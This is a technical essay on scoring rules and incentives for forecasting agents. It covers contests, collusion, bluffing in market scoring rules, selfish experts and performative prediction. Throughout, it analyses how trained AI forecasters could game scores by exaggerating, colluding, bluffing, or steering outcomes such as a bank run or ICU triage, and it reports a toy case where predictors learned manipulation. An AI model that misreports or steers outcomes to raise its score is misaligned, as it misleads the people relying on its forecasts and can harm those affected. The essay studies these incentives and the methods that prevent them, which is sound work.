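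In a large field, a forecaster also benefits from variance. To come first among 100 equally skilled contestants, a forecaster needs a total roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If totals follow a bell curve, an honest entry reaches that mark about 0.6% of the time. An entry with an expected total 0.2 standard deviations lower but a spread 20% larger reaches it 1.2% of the time.

### A lottery that restores honesty

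Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while each forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. They therefore propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With scores R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

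1/n + (1/n)·(Rᵢ − average R of the others).

The chances add up to one, and each forecaster's chance rises linearly with her own score. She therefore maximizes her chance by reporting honestly, as she would under Kilgour and Gerchak's payments. As with Hossain and Okui's lottery, her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The table compares three arrangements for a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% and whose only rival reports 60%.

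| Her report | Expected relative Brier score | Chance of winning, best score wins | Chance of winning, ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.01 | 40% | 49.5% |
| 60% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | −0.01 | 60% | 49.5% |
| 100% | −0.16 | 60% | 42% |

The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With n forecasters and a single event, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues show that no other honest contest can improve on ELF for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions that include always giving the more accurate forecaster the better chance. They also show that no smooth, anonymous and strictly honest contest can reliably rank forecasters by the log score, because the log score's penalties are unbounded.

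With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This version, called I-ELF, picks the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of independent events grows. Honest reporting is still strictly best if forecasters believe that one event tells them nothing about the others.

But it needs many events. Suppose one forecaster is always right with full confidence and 99 others are always wrong with full confidence. The good forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has slightly less than 1%. After 100 events, she has won two lotteries on average, but usually at least one of the 99 has won four or more.

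Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, reduce the number of events by accepting approximate honesty. They use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, and pick forecaster i with probability proportional to

exp(η × total score of i).

The number η controls how strongly the choice favours forecasters with high total scores. When η is small, one event has little effect on any forecaster's chance of being chosen, and that chance is almost linear in her score for the event. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is strictly worse for her than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

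The next table applies their bounds to a contest that should have a 95% chance of choosing a forecaster nearly as accurate as the best one. A forecaster counts as nearly as accurate if the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities is at most 0.1 larger than the best forecaster's.

| Contest | Events that suffice, 100 forecasters | Events that suffice, 10,000 forecasters |
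|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| A lottery for each event | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |

These numbers of events are sufficient, but a real contest may need far fewer, so their growth is more informative than their size. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the per-event lottery needs a number of events that grows at least in proportion to n log n. Multiplicative weights need a number proportional to log n, as in a contest among honest forecasters. The table uses η = 0.0025, which keeps every sensible report within one percentage point of the forecaster's belief. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events, too few for any of the guarantees for strategic forecasters to apply at this level of accuracy.

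### Paying reporters as a team

A trainer who prefers cooperation may reward agents for their combined score. Suppose one agent believes 30% and another 70%. If they report those numbers, their Brier scores add up to −0.58 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, the total is −0.50 in either case, so they gain 0.08 without knowing anything more about the event.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event allows such a guaranteed gain whenever the members of a coalition disagree. For equally weighted members, the shared report r satisfies

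G′(r) = average of G′(pᵢ).

The coalition then gains the sum of G(r) − G(pᵢ) − G′(pᵢ)(r − pᵢ) over its members, whatever the outcome. Each term is how far the convex curve G lies, at r, above its tangent at pᵢ, so it is positive unless pᵢ = r. Under the Brier score, the shared report r is the ordinary average of the members' probabilities. Under the log score, it is the probability whose log-odds are the average of the members' log-odds. If two members believe 10% and 40%, r is 25% under the Brier score, about 21% under the log score and 27.5% under the spherical score.

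An intermediary can collect the gain without telling anyone. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that accepts people's forecasts, pays each person what their own forecast would have earned, and submits the shared report instead. The portal makes a profit whenever its customers disagree.

Under relative scoring, forecasters who collude gain at the expense of the others. If all n forecasters collude, they gain nothing, because their scores always add up to zero. If only c of them collude, Kilgour and Gerchak's rule leaves them with (n − c)/(n − 1) of the gain they would have made from ordinary scores. With four forecasters, the pair at 30% and 70% still gains about 0.053. In a large group whose members have similar spreads of opinion, the most profitable coalition contains half of the forecasters.

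A combined reward alone doesn't produce this behaviour. If an agent can't communicate, its report affects only its own part of the total, so its best report is still its own belief. Coordination also isn't necessarily dishonest. Suppose two agents start from even odds and see independent evidence that takes one to 70% and the other to 90%, which together implies about 95%. If both report the average, 80%, their combined score is 0.02 higher than with separate reports, whatever the outcome. If both report 95% instead, that adds another 0.048 on average. Agents that share their evidence and learn from outcomes therefore have a reason to report the pooled probability, which is more accurate than either separate report.

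The payer still loses information about how much the agents disagreed. Chun and Shachter point out that a false consensus can mislead a decision maker who weights forecasters by reputation. A payer who uses the Brier score and needs only the weighted average loses nothing, because a coalition that reports its average leaves the weighted average unchanged.

### Paying for improvements to a shared forecast

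In the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, agents revise one public forecast in turn. An agent that changes it from p_old to p_new receives

S(p_new, outcome) − S(p_old, outcome).

An agent that reports once can't change p_old, the forecast before its own, so its best report is the honest one. When the payments are added up, the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the payer owes only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the starting one. With the Brier score and a starting forecast of 50%, the payer never owes more than 0.25 in total, however many agents take part.

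An agent that reports more than once can use its first report to influence the forecasts that it is later rewarded for correcting. The computer scientist Yiling Chen and her co-authors found that such agents may bluff or delay. For example, suppose a product will launch on time only if its hardware and software are both ready, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready. The public forecast starts at 25%. Agent H knows about the hardware and reports first, agent W knows about the software and reports second, and H then has another turn.

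H's honest report is 50% if the hardware is ready and 0% if it isn't. Suppose W believes whatever H's first report implies and treats an unchanged forecast as uninformative. The table gives H's expected reward over its two turns.

| Hardware | H is honest at once | H waits for its second turn | H first reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Not ready | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

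Waiting doubles H's reward, because W's report reveals whether the software is ready and H can combine that with what it knows about the hardware. When the hardware isn't ready, H gains even more by bluffing. It raises the forecast to 50%, which lowers its score by 0.1875. Half the time, W then finds that the software is ready and raises the forecast to 100%, and H gains a full point by lowering it to 0%.

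W loses 0.25 on average when it believes this bluff, so if it learns from its rewards, it will learn to distrust H's first report. The bluff then earns H less, and the shared forecast is less informative in the meantime. Delay isn't always profitable either. If both agents have read the same news, whoever reports first earns the reward for the whole improvement and the other earns nothing, so each has a reason to report immediately.

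Agents can also collude in this arrangement. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition can profit from agreeing on a report if an outsider reports before each of its members and doesn't react to their reports.

A trainer can remove some of these incentives by choosing how to assign credit. If the update reinforces each report only for its own improvement to the forecast, H gets no credit on its first turn for what it earns on its second, so its best first report is honest, as it would be if H reported only once. If the update uses the total reward from the whole exchange, as it does when every token gets the same advantage, it also reinforces profitable delays and bluffs.

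### When today's score sets tomorrow's influence

Forecasters often work for influence instead of direct payment. An editor who combines several forecasts may give more weight to forecasters who have done well, and a company may route more questions to its most accurate model. Online learning studies algorithms that make these choices over many rounds. Researchers measure an algorithm's performance by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single forecaster. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero.

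*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) assumes that each expert wants the highest possible weight. The standard algorithms multiply an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss after each round. If the loss is the squared error, an expert maximizes her expected weight by reporting her belief, so eliciting honest reports doesn't require a new algorithm.

The absolute error |p − outcome| gives the same incentives as the linear score, so an expert reports 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to her belief. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, one expert believes 49% and another 100%. The first reports 0% and the second 100%, so the algorithm receives evenly split reports, although the average belief is nearly 75%.

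The payer can update the weights with a proper score even if she ultimately cares about absolute error, but the mismatch makes her predictions less accurate. When experts are honest, a deterministic algorithm can keep its long-run loss to at most twice that of the best expert. When they are selfish, the ordinary update can lose at least four times as much as the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers' best deterministic algorithm that gives selfish experts an incentive to report honestly uses the spherical score and guarantees a factor of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A randomized algorithm can achieve no regret with honest experts, while their best randomized algorithm that keeps selfish experts honest guarantees a factor of 2.62. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that no natural algorithm can achieve no regret with selfish experts under absolute error.

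Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on her share of the total weight, and that total depends on the outcome. For example, an expert might believe an event has a 50% chance while two others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so a given improvement in her own weight raises her share by more than it would if the event didn't happen. She therefore does best by overstating the probability, reporting about 51% when η is 0.1 and 53% when it is 0.5.

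Their solution, the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), applies a relative score to each expert's share of the weight:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)].

The new share is linear in the expert's own loss, so she maximizes its expected value by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) states more generally that algorithms with updates linear in the loss give experts an incentive to report honestly. WSU is no-regret, and its regret guarantee matches, up to a constant, the best possible one for general losses with honest experts.

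This argument covers experts who care only about the next round. An expert who plans further ahead can sometimes gain from misreporting under WSU, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. Two later results deal with experts who care about any combination of future rounds:

- Frongillo and colleagues show that ordinary multiplicative weights keep reports within 4η of beliefs in this setting too. With a suitably small η, the algorithm has no regret relative to what the experts actually believe.
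- Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, achieve exact honesty. Before each choice, their algorithm goes through the past events and picks one expert at random for each. That expert gets a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × loss, and the algorithm chooses the expert with the fewest points. A better expected score can only lower an expert's chance of a penalty, so honesty is best for every future round.

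The table gives the guarantees for K experts over T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | What experts care about | Honesty | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | The next round | Exact | 2√(T ln K) |
| Multiplicative weights | Any future rounds | Within 4η | 2√(10·T ln K) |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Any future rounds | Exact | Roughly proportional to √(TK) |

With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the first bound is 0.030 per round and the second is 0.096. In the second case, reports stay within about two percentage points of beliefs. The last bound, for exact honesty from experts who plan ahead, grows with √K instead of √(ln K), so it becomes large when there are many experts. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that this growth is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps reports exactly honest, but they haven't proved it.

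Learning is slower when the algorithm sees only the report of the expert it chose. Freeman and colleagues' version of WSU for that case has regret of order at most T^(2/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* shows that this version's worst case is no better. Komiyama and colleagues also obtain regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for experts who plan ahead.

Related events cause less trouble here than in a one-off contest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) explains that experts see each outcome before they forecast the next event, so they can use what they have learned in their next report. Frongillo and colleagues' guarantees still hold if accuracy is judged against these updated probabilities.

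The guarantees don't transfer directly to agents that are still being trained. Frongillo and colleagues assume that experts avoid any strategy that is certain to be worse than another, but a learning agent may use such a strategy for a long time before it learns from its rewards to stop. Like Komiyama and colleagues, they also treat the experts' beliefs as fixed in advance. But a trained agent's forecasts depend on its earlier rewards, which depend on how the algorithm and the other agents behaved.

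### Whether learning agents would find these misreports

Few if any published experiments from 2025 or 2026 have tested whether language models misreport when trained together on scored forecasts. Turtel and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Afifi and colleagues all trained their forecasting models without rival agents. Recent research on competing forecasters has focused on designing the rules, as in Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm and *WOMAC*'s (2025) mechanism for prediction competitions.

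Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on real forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. Over a season of 267 games, WSU had nearly the same regret as the standard algorithm it was modelled on, while another standard algorithm, Hedge, did better than both. The contest had already finished, so the forecasters couldn't respond to the algorithms. The test therefore measured how much accuracy the honest update loses when every algorithm receives the same reports, but couldn't show whether forecasters would have exploited the standard algorithms.

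A contest for a single prize creates an incentive to exaggerate that is large enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary training run, provided that it tries exaggerated reports. Against a rival who reports 60%, moving from 60% to 70% raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. That advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 100 events. Under an ordinary Brier reward, the advantage of an honest 70% over 60% takes about 340 events to reach that threshold.

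A useful experiment would generate events with known probabilities and train agents with separate parameters under each arrangement, using the same scoring rule throughout. Theory makes a different prediction for each:

- Under relative scores with simultaneous reports, agents should be as accurate as an agent trained alone.
- With one prize and ten agents that all know the chance is 60%, about six should report near 100% and four near 0%. Replacing the prize with the ELF lottery should bring them back toward 60%.
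- With a team reward and private messages, agents whose separate evidence implies 70% and 90% should both report about 95% if they have learned to pool it. If they have only learned to hide their disagreement, both should report 80%.
- In the launch example, H should delay or bluff when training credits its first report with later rewards, and should be honest when training credits each report separately.

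The experiment would also have to record which reports the agents sampled. If they stay honest in the winner-take-all contest without ever trying an exaggerated report, they may not have discovered that exaggerating improves their chance of winning. To check this, the experimenter could start some runs with agents that already use the whole scale and see whether they keep their extreme reports. She could also pair trained agents with unfamiliar rivals. If an agent exaggerates against every rival, and not only those it trained with, it has learned a general habit that could persist when it forecasts alone.

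## How far a report drifts when it changes the outcome

A forecaster without rivals can also gain from misreporting if people act on its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. A high figure leads readers to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Write f(p) for the probability of a run once the newspaper has published p. In their example,

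f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A fixed point is a report that is still accurate once published, so that p = f(p). This bank has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Publishing 30% would lead to a 25% chance of a run, and publishing 80% would lead to an 82% chance.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The performatively optimal report maximizes the expected score S(p, f(p)), which accounts for the report's influence on the outcome. The table compares four reports for the bank.

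| Report | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

A report of 100% earns the best expected Brier score, although it isn't a fixed point. An agent that maximizes this score would therefore report that a bank run is certain, even though the chance of a run would be only 10% if the newspaper published 10%. Under the log score, a report of 100% risks an infinite penalty, so the best report is about 97%, which leads to a 94% chance of a run. The row for 60% illustrates the point in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a perfectly accurate report can still score badly.

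Oesterheld and colleagues also call fixed points "self-fulfilling", but in everyday use the term implies that a forecast helps cause the outcome. A forecast that the sun will rise is accurate but doesn't cause the sunrise. In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the online post behind the paper, one author accepts that the everyday meaning may require at least two fixed points, as in the bank example.

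### The condition for the best report

Replacing q with f(p) in the earlier formula for the expected score gives

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G′(p)·(f(p) − p).

Differentiate with respect to p, and two copies of G′ cancel again:

slope = G″(p)·(f(p) − p) + G′(p)·f′(p).

The first term is the usual pull toward the true probability. The second is the agent's gain from changing that probability. G′(p) equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra score the agent gets if the event happens, and f′(p) measures how much a slightly higher report raises the event's probability. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so

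p − f(p) = G′(p)·f′(p)/G″(p).

This is the earlier side-payment formula with G′(p)·f′(p) as the slope of the payment.

Under the three standard rules, an agent earns more when the outcome it reported as more likely happens, so G′ is positive above 50% and negative below. The agent therefore shifts its report in whichever direction makes the event more predictable. Its report ends up too far from 50% if people's reactions reinforce the forecast, and too close to 50% if they counteract it.

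Suppose that f is a straight line with slope 0.2 and a fixed point at 0.8, so f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8). Under the Brier score, the condition becomes

0.8·(p − 0.8) = 0.2·(p − 0.5),

and the best report is 0.9. The true probability is then 0.82, and the expected score is −0.154, compared with −0.160 for the honest report of 0.8. The agent accepts a squared error of 0.0064 to reduce the variance of the outcome, which also counts against its Brier score, from 0.16 to 0.1476.

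The choice of rule matters a good deal here. The table uses the same f.

| Scoring rule | Best report | True probability afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.044 |
| Brier | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| Spherical | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.160 |

The log score does best because exaggeration pushes reports toward 0 and 1, and its curvature rises near those extremes. The spherical score's curvature falls near them. If the slope were −0.2 instead, so that people counteracted the forecast, the best report under the Brier score would be about 0.757, and the true probability would be 0.809.

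When the report influences the outcome strongly enough, the best report is either 0% or 100%. For a straight-line f, this happens once the slope reaches 0.5, because the expected Brier score then has no peak between 0 and 1. Even at a slope of 0.2, the best report is 100% whenever the fixed point is 87.5% or higher.

### How common and how large the errors are

At a fixed point, p − f(p) is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if G′ or f′ is also zero there. For the standard rules, this means that the fixed point is exactly 50% or that the agent's influence vanishes there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, this has probability zero, for any number of outcomes. Optimal reports are therefore almost never fixed points, but under this theorem the errors can still be tiny.

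If changing the report on a yes/no event moves the true probability by at most L times as much, their bound limits the error to 0.5L under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the log score. With L = 0.2, these limits are 10 and 4.5 percentage points, not far above the errors in the table. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L.

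Small errors in percentage points can still be serious for rare events. If the fixed point is 1% and the slope is again 0.2, the best report under the log score is about 0.42%, while the true probability is 0.88%. The agent therefore reports about half the true probability, and under the Brier score it reports zero.

A report can also be nearly accurate but very far from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an example with a single fixed point at 80%, where lowering the report lowers the true probability, f, by almost as much. If the agent reports 0, the true probability drops to 2.4%. Its expected Brier score is then −0.024, much better than the −0.16 it would get at the fixed point. Checking the forecasts against outcomes would show an error of only 2.4 points, even though the agent's report had moved the event's probability almost 78 points below the fixed point.

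### Scoring rules designed to limit the error

For yes/no events, a payer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a rule whose slope G′ is always small relative to its curvature G″. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, G(p) = e^(Kp), for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. The error is f′(p)/K, so if the slope of f never exceeds 1, K = 100 keeps the error within one percentage point.

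The drawback is that the penalty for a misreport of a given size varies enormously with the probability. With K = 100, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may be much worse at predicting probabilities near one half. They also prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this drawback. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially, even among probabilities from 25% to 75%.

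The exponential rule also gives the agent a higher reward if the event occurs, whatever it reports, because G′ is always positive. With K = 20, its best report for the bank is about 95%, which leads to a 93% chance of a run. Under the mirror-image rule, G(p) = e^(−Kp), the best report is about 8% and the chance of a run is about 9%. Both reports are fairly accurate, but the trainer's choice of rule determines whether the bank is likely to survive. More generally, because G is convex, no strictly proper rule favours a fixed point that lies between two others.

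With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f of a given strength. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for weak influences the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence. A geometric picture suggests why. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a surface above it. An agent may be able to move its report along a contour line of this surface and so push the true probabilities uphill, toward higher scores. The curvature of G along the contour limits that move, and it equals the steepness of the surface divided by the contour's radius of curvature. Keeping the error small everywhere would therefore require every contour to bend as tightly as a very small circle. The contours of a convex surface lie inside one another, so they can't all be tiny and still cover the triangle.

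### Simulations and a model with audits

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score. They drew 1,000 random linear functions f and found the best report for 948 of them; they stopped each of the other searches after two minutes. The average error was 0.100, and half of the errors were below 0.076. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These are all straight-line distances across the five probabilities. For example, moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of 0.1.

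The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from a uniform forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). This fits the formula, because steering the outcome raises the expected score most where G is steep. Oesterheld and colleagues describe these as toy models. Random linear functions don't show how strongly real readers react to a forecast, so the averages can't be used as estimates for any actual forecasting system.

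*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) examines whether the threat of an audit would keep a forecaster honest. In its "drift" model, the published forecast pulls an event's probability part of the way from its original value toward the forecast. An audit may expose the forecaster, and the expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the report and the original probability. With an original probability of 80%, a pull of 0.2 and no audit, the best report under the Brier score is 90%, as in the example above. An expected penalty equal to the squared distance lowers the best report to 83.75%, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 80.6%.

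Chan proves that, for every strictly proper rule, no finite audit penalty completely removes the misreport unless the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%. A small deviation from the original probability adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the gain from influencing the event is proportional to the deviation. His solution is to pay a constant salary and rely on the audit to keep the forecaster honest, but he says it's unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The audit also requires some knowledge of the original probability, which is what the forecaster was supposed to provide.

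Chan's second model, "reversion", covers forecasts that undermine themselves. If a pollster calls an election a near certainty, the favourite's supporters may stay home. Suppose the favourite originally has an 80% chance. Under Chan's formula, publishing 80% reduces that chance to 69%, and the fixed point is about 73%. The best report under the Brier score is 68%, which gives the favourite a 76% chance. Chan's definition of honesty is weak here because it treats any report other than the original 80% as manipulation, even though 80% would be wrong by the time people voted.

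### Decisions that depend on a threshold

The bounds above assume that people react smoothly, but many decisions change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No report is accurate for them, because any report above 70% reduces the risk to 20%, and any report of 70% or below leaves it at 90%.

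The best-scoring report is 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. Its expected Brier score is −0.13, while a report of 71% would score −0.42. After a report of 70%, the risk stays at 90%, so the report is 20 points too low, and the patients don't get the treatment that would save most of them. The 70% report scores better because a 90% risk is more predictable than a 20% risk, and 70% is closer to 90% than to 20%, so the agent could choose it without preferring that patients die.

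Boeken and colleagues give a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose many infections are certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials impose it exactly when the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%. Every forecast is then wrong. The report with the best Brier score is 50%, at which officials don't impose distancing and many infections follow. A continuous f always has at least one fixed point, so these two cases have no accurate report because the threshold is abrupt.

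### Evidence from markets and trained predictors

Prediction-market prices are public forecasts, and people's reactions to them can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that self-fulfilling effects are clearest for expectations about interest rates, because the traders who watch the forecast also strongly influence the outcome. In elections, a result that seems inevitable may instead discourage the favourite's supporters or mobilize the opposition. In the notation above, f′ is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Traders could react more weakly or more strongly to an AI system's forecast than to a market's.

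In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro anonymized data from the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis. Some prompts explained the investor George Soros's theory that market prices affect the economic conditions they are supposed to reflect. The explanation's effect on accuracy varied with the model and the amount of history provided. The experiment tests whether models can use the idea of a feedback loop. Both episodes were long over, so the forecasts couldn't move any prices and the models had no incentive to try to move them.

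Hudson provides more direct evidence that a trained predictor can learn to exploit its influence. In his setting, an agent predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a decision maker then chooses one. Boeken and colleagues illustrate the resulting incentive with a forecaster who falsely warns of a terrible jam on Route A, where traffic is hard to predict. Everyone then takes the more predictable Route B, and nobody checks the warning. In Hudson's toy environment, where such an incentive was present, predictors learned manipulation of this general kind, and a different training objective could later remove it. The result doesn't show how often predictors would learn to manipulate in real training.

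How a trainer obtains outcomes affects whether the incentive exists at all. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title as Perdomo and colleagues' paper, distinguishes two ways to predict well: learning how the world currently behaves, and steering it toward outcomes that are easier to predict. In the example with a fixed point of 80%, moving the report to 90% lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.010 if the true probability stays at 80%. Steering that probability to 82% then raises the expected reward by 0.016. Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues trained their forecasting models on events that had already resolved, so the models could predict well only by learning.

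The incentive could appear if a trainer published each report and rewarded the model with the score it then received. That reward would include any benefit from steering the outcome, so a policy gradient would reflect the benefit whether or not the model understood its influence. But a small benefit would be hard to detect. In the same example, it would take about 17,000 published forecasts of 90% and as many of 80%, all on separate events, for the average advantage of 90% to reach twice its standard error. In the intensive care example, the score difference is so large that a handful of patients would be enough.

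Hudson also lists ways that a model could come to steer without such training:

- It might search over possible reports and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or customers might repeatedly select the models with the best scores, some of which scored well because they influenced events.
- A model trained only on past events might generalize to pursuing a high score when its reports do have an influence.
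- Developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Selection is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can happen after a training run in which the model had no opportunity to steer outcomes. A company that compares forecasting systems by their scores on live, published questions would reward steering as well as forecasting skill.

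## Which methods keep reports accurate when they change the outcome

Redesigning the scoring rule can shrink the error for yes/no events, but only if its penalties are very uneven. A trainer can also keep an ordinary proper score and change either how the agent learns from it or what she asks the agent to forecast.

Consider again the forecast with a fixed point of 0.8, where raising the report by ten points raises the true probability by two. Suppose the training program publishes a report, waits for the outcome, and then differentiates the Brier score with respect to the report. It treats the outcome as a fixed number, so the average slope is

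G″(p)·(f(p) − p) = 1.6·(0.8 − p),

and the report settles at 0.8. A policy gradient instead compares the scores that different reports received. If the trainer publishes every sampled report and each produces its own outcome, the scores include the reports' influence. The slope then gains the term G′(p)·f′(p) and becomes 1.08 − 1.2p, so the report heads for 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible report and picks the highest, has the same problem.

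A trainer who needs a policy gradient, as most do for forecasts written as text, can still prevent a report from influencing the outcome it is scored against. She publishes one report and updates the model on a second, independently sampled report scored against the same outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that decoupled approval, an existing reinforcement-learning method, separates the published report from the scored one in this way. If the model reports 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, the event happens 81% of the time, and an unpublished report of 0.8 outscores one of 0.9 by 0.008 on average. When each report is published and scored against the outcome it caused, 0.9 outscores 0.8 by 0.006 on average.

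### Retraining until the forecast settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would score better on the outcomes that its own use produces. For a single probability and a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, meaning reports that equal the probability they produce. Their biased-coin example shows how stability differs from optimality under the Brier score. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 + μ when the report is 0.5, and changes by ε times any change in the report. The stable report is then 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε), while the performatively optimal report is 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.24 and ε = 0.2, the stable report is 0.8 and the optimal report is 0.9.

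Repeated risk minimization is one way to reach a stable report. The trainer deploys a model, collects the outcomes, fits the best model to them, and repeats. With unlimited data, each round replaces the report p with f(p). Starting from 0.5, the next reports in the example are 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798, and the distance from the stable report of 0.8 shrinks by a factor of five each round.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. For a single Brier-scored probability, it converges if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. If people overreact, full retraining can move the forecast further from the fixed point each time. Suppose a traffic forecast has a fixed point of 50% and a slope of −1.2. A forecast of 60% leads to a 38% chance of a jam, so retraining changes the forecast to 38%.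 That leads to a 64% chance, and a forecast of 64% leads to a 33% chance. Small gradient steps would settle at 50%, because each one moves the forecast only part of the way toward f(p).

Neither full retraining nor small gradient steps help if no accurate report exists. In the intensive care example, where doctors give extra care above a predicted risk of 70%, full retraining alternates between forecasts of 90% and 20%. Small gradient steps push the report up when it is at or below 70% and down when it is higher, so it stays near 70%, close to the report an agent seeking the best score would choose.

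For larger models, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability for cases where outcomes depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits public forecasts, since readers react to the number they see.

### Accurate forecasts of a bank run

A method that finds fixed points doesn't necessarily find a good one. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the slopes of f are 0.40, 1.225 and 0.64. Retraining corrects small errors around 10% and 90%, where the slope is below 1, but magnifies them around 60%, where it is above 1. If the first published forecast is 59%, retraining eventually brings it down to 10%, whereas a first forecast of 61% rises to 90%.

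Both results are accurate, but one is a disaster for the bank. An agent that learned this way wouldn't have chosen the disaster to improve its score, as an agent seeking the performative optimum might, but depositors would still lose their money. The trainer therefore has to choose the starting point carefully, for example by using a model whose forecasts reflect how rarely banks fail. She also has to notice when a temporary scare has pushed a forecast past 60%.

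### Regret and small traders

Oesterheld and colleagues get accurate reports from two other arrangements. One uses regret, but measures it against an adviser who sees each published report p, knows the resulting probability f(p) and can't influence the outcome. They prove, under continuity and boundedness conditions, that the agent's average regret approaches zero exactly when its average error |f(p) − p| does.

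Whether minimizing regret keeps reports accurate depends on which outcomes the trainer uses to score alternative reports. In the example, a report of 0.8 makes the true probability 0.8, and a report of 0.9 makes it 0.82. If the trainer scores alternatives on the outcomes that followed the agent's actual reports, the regret of an agent that always reports 0.9 keeps growing, because reporting 0.82 would score 0.0064 better per forecast on average. If the trainer instead scores each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused, an agent that reports 0.8 has an average regret of 0.006 relative to one that reports 0.9. Minimizing this second kind of regret gives the agent an incentive to steer the outcome again.

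The other arrangement is a simplified prediction market. The public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader receives a proper score for her own report. Her gain from steering the outcome is proportional to her weight, so the bound on her error is too. With 100 equally weighted traders and a slope of 0.2, a trader scored with the Brier rule reports within 0.1 percentage points of the true probability in equilibrium.

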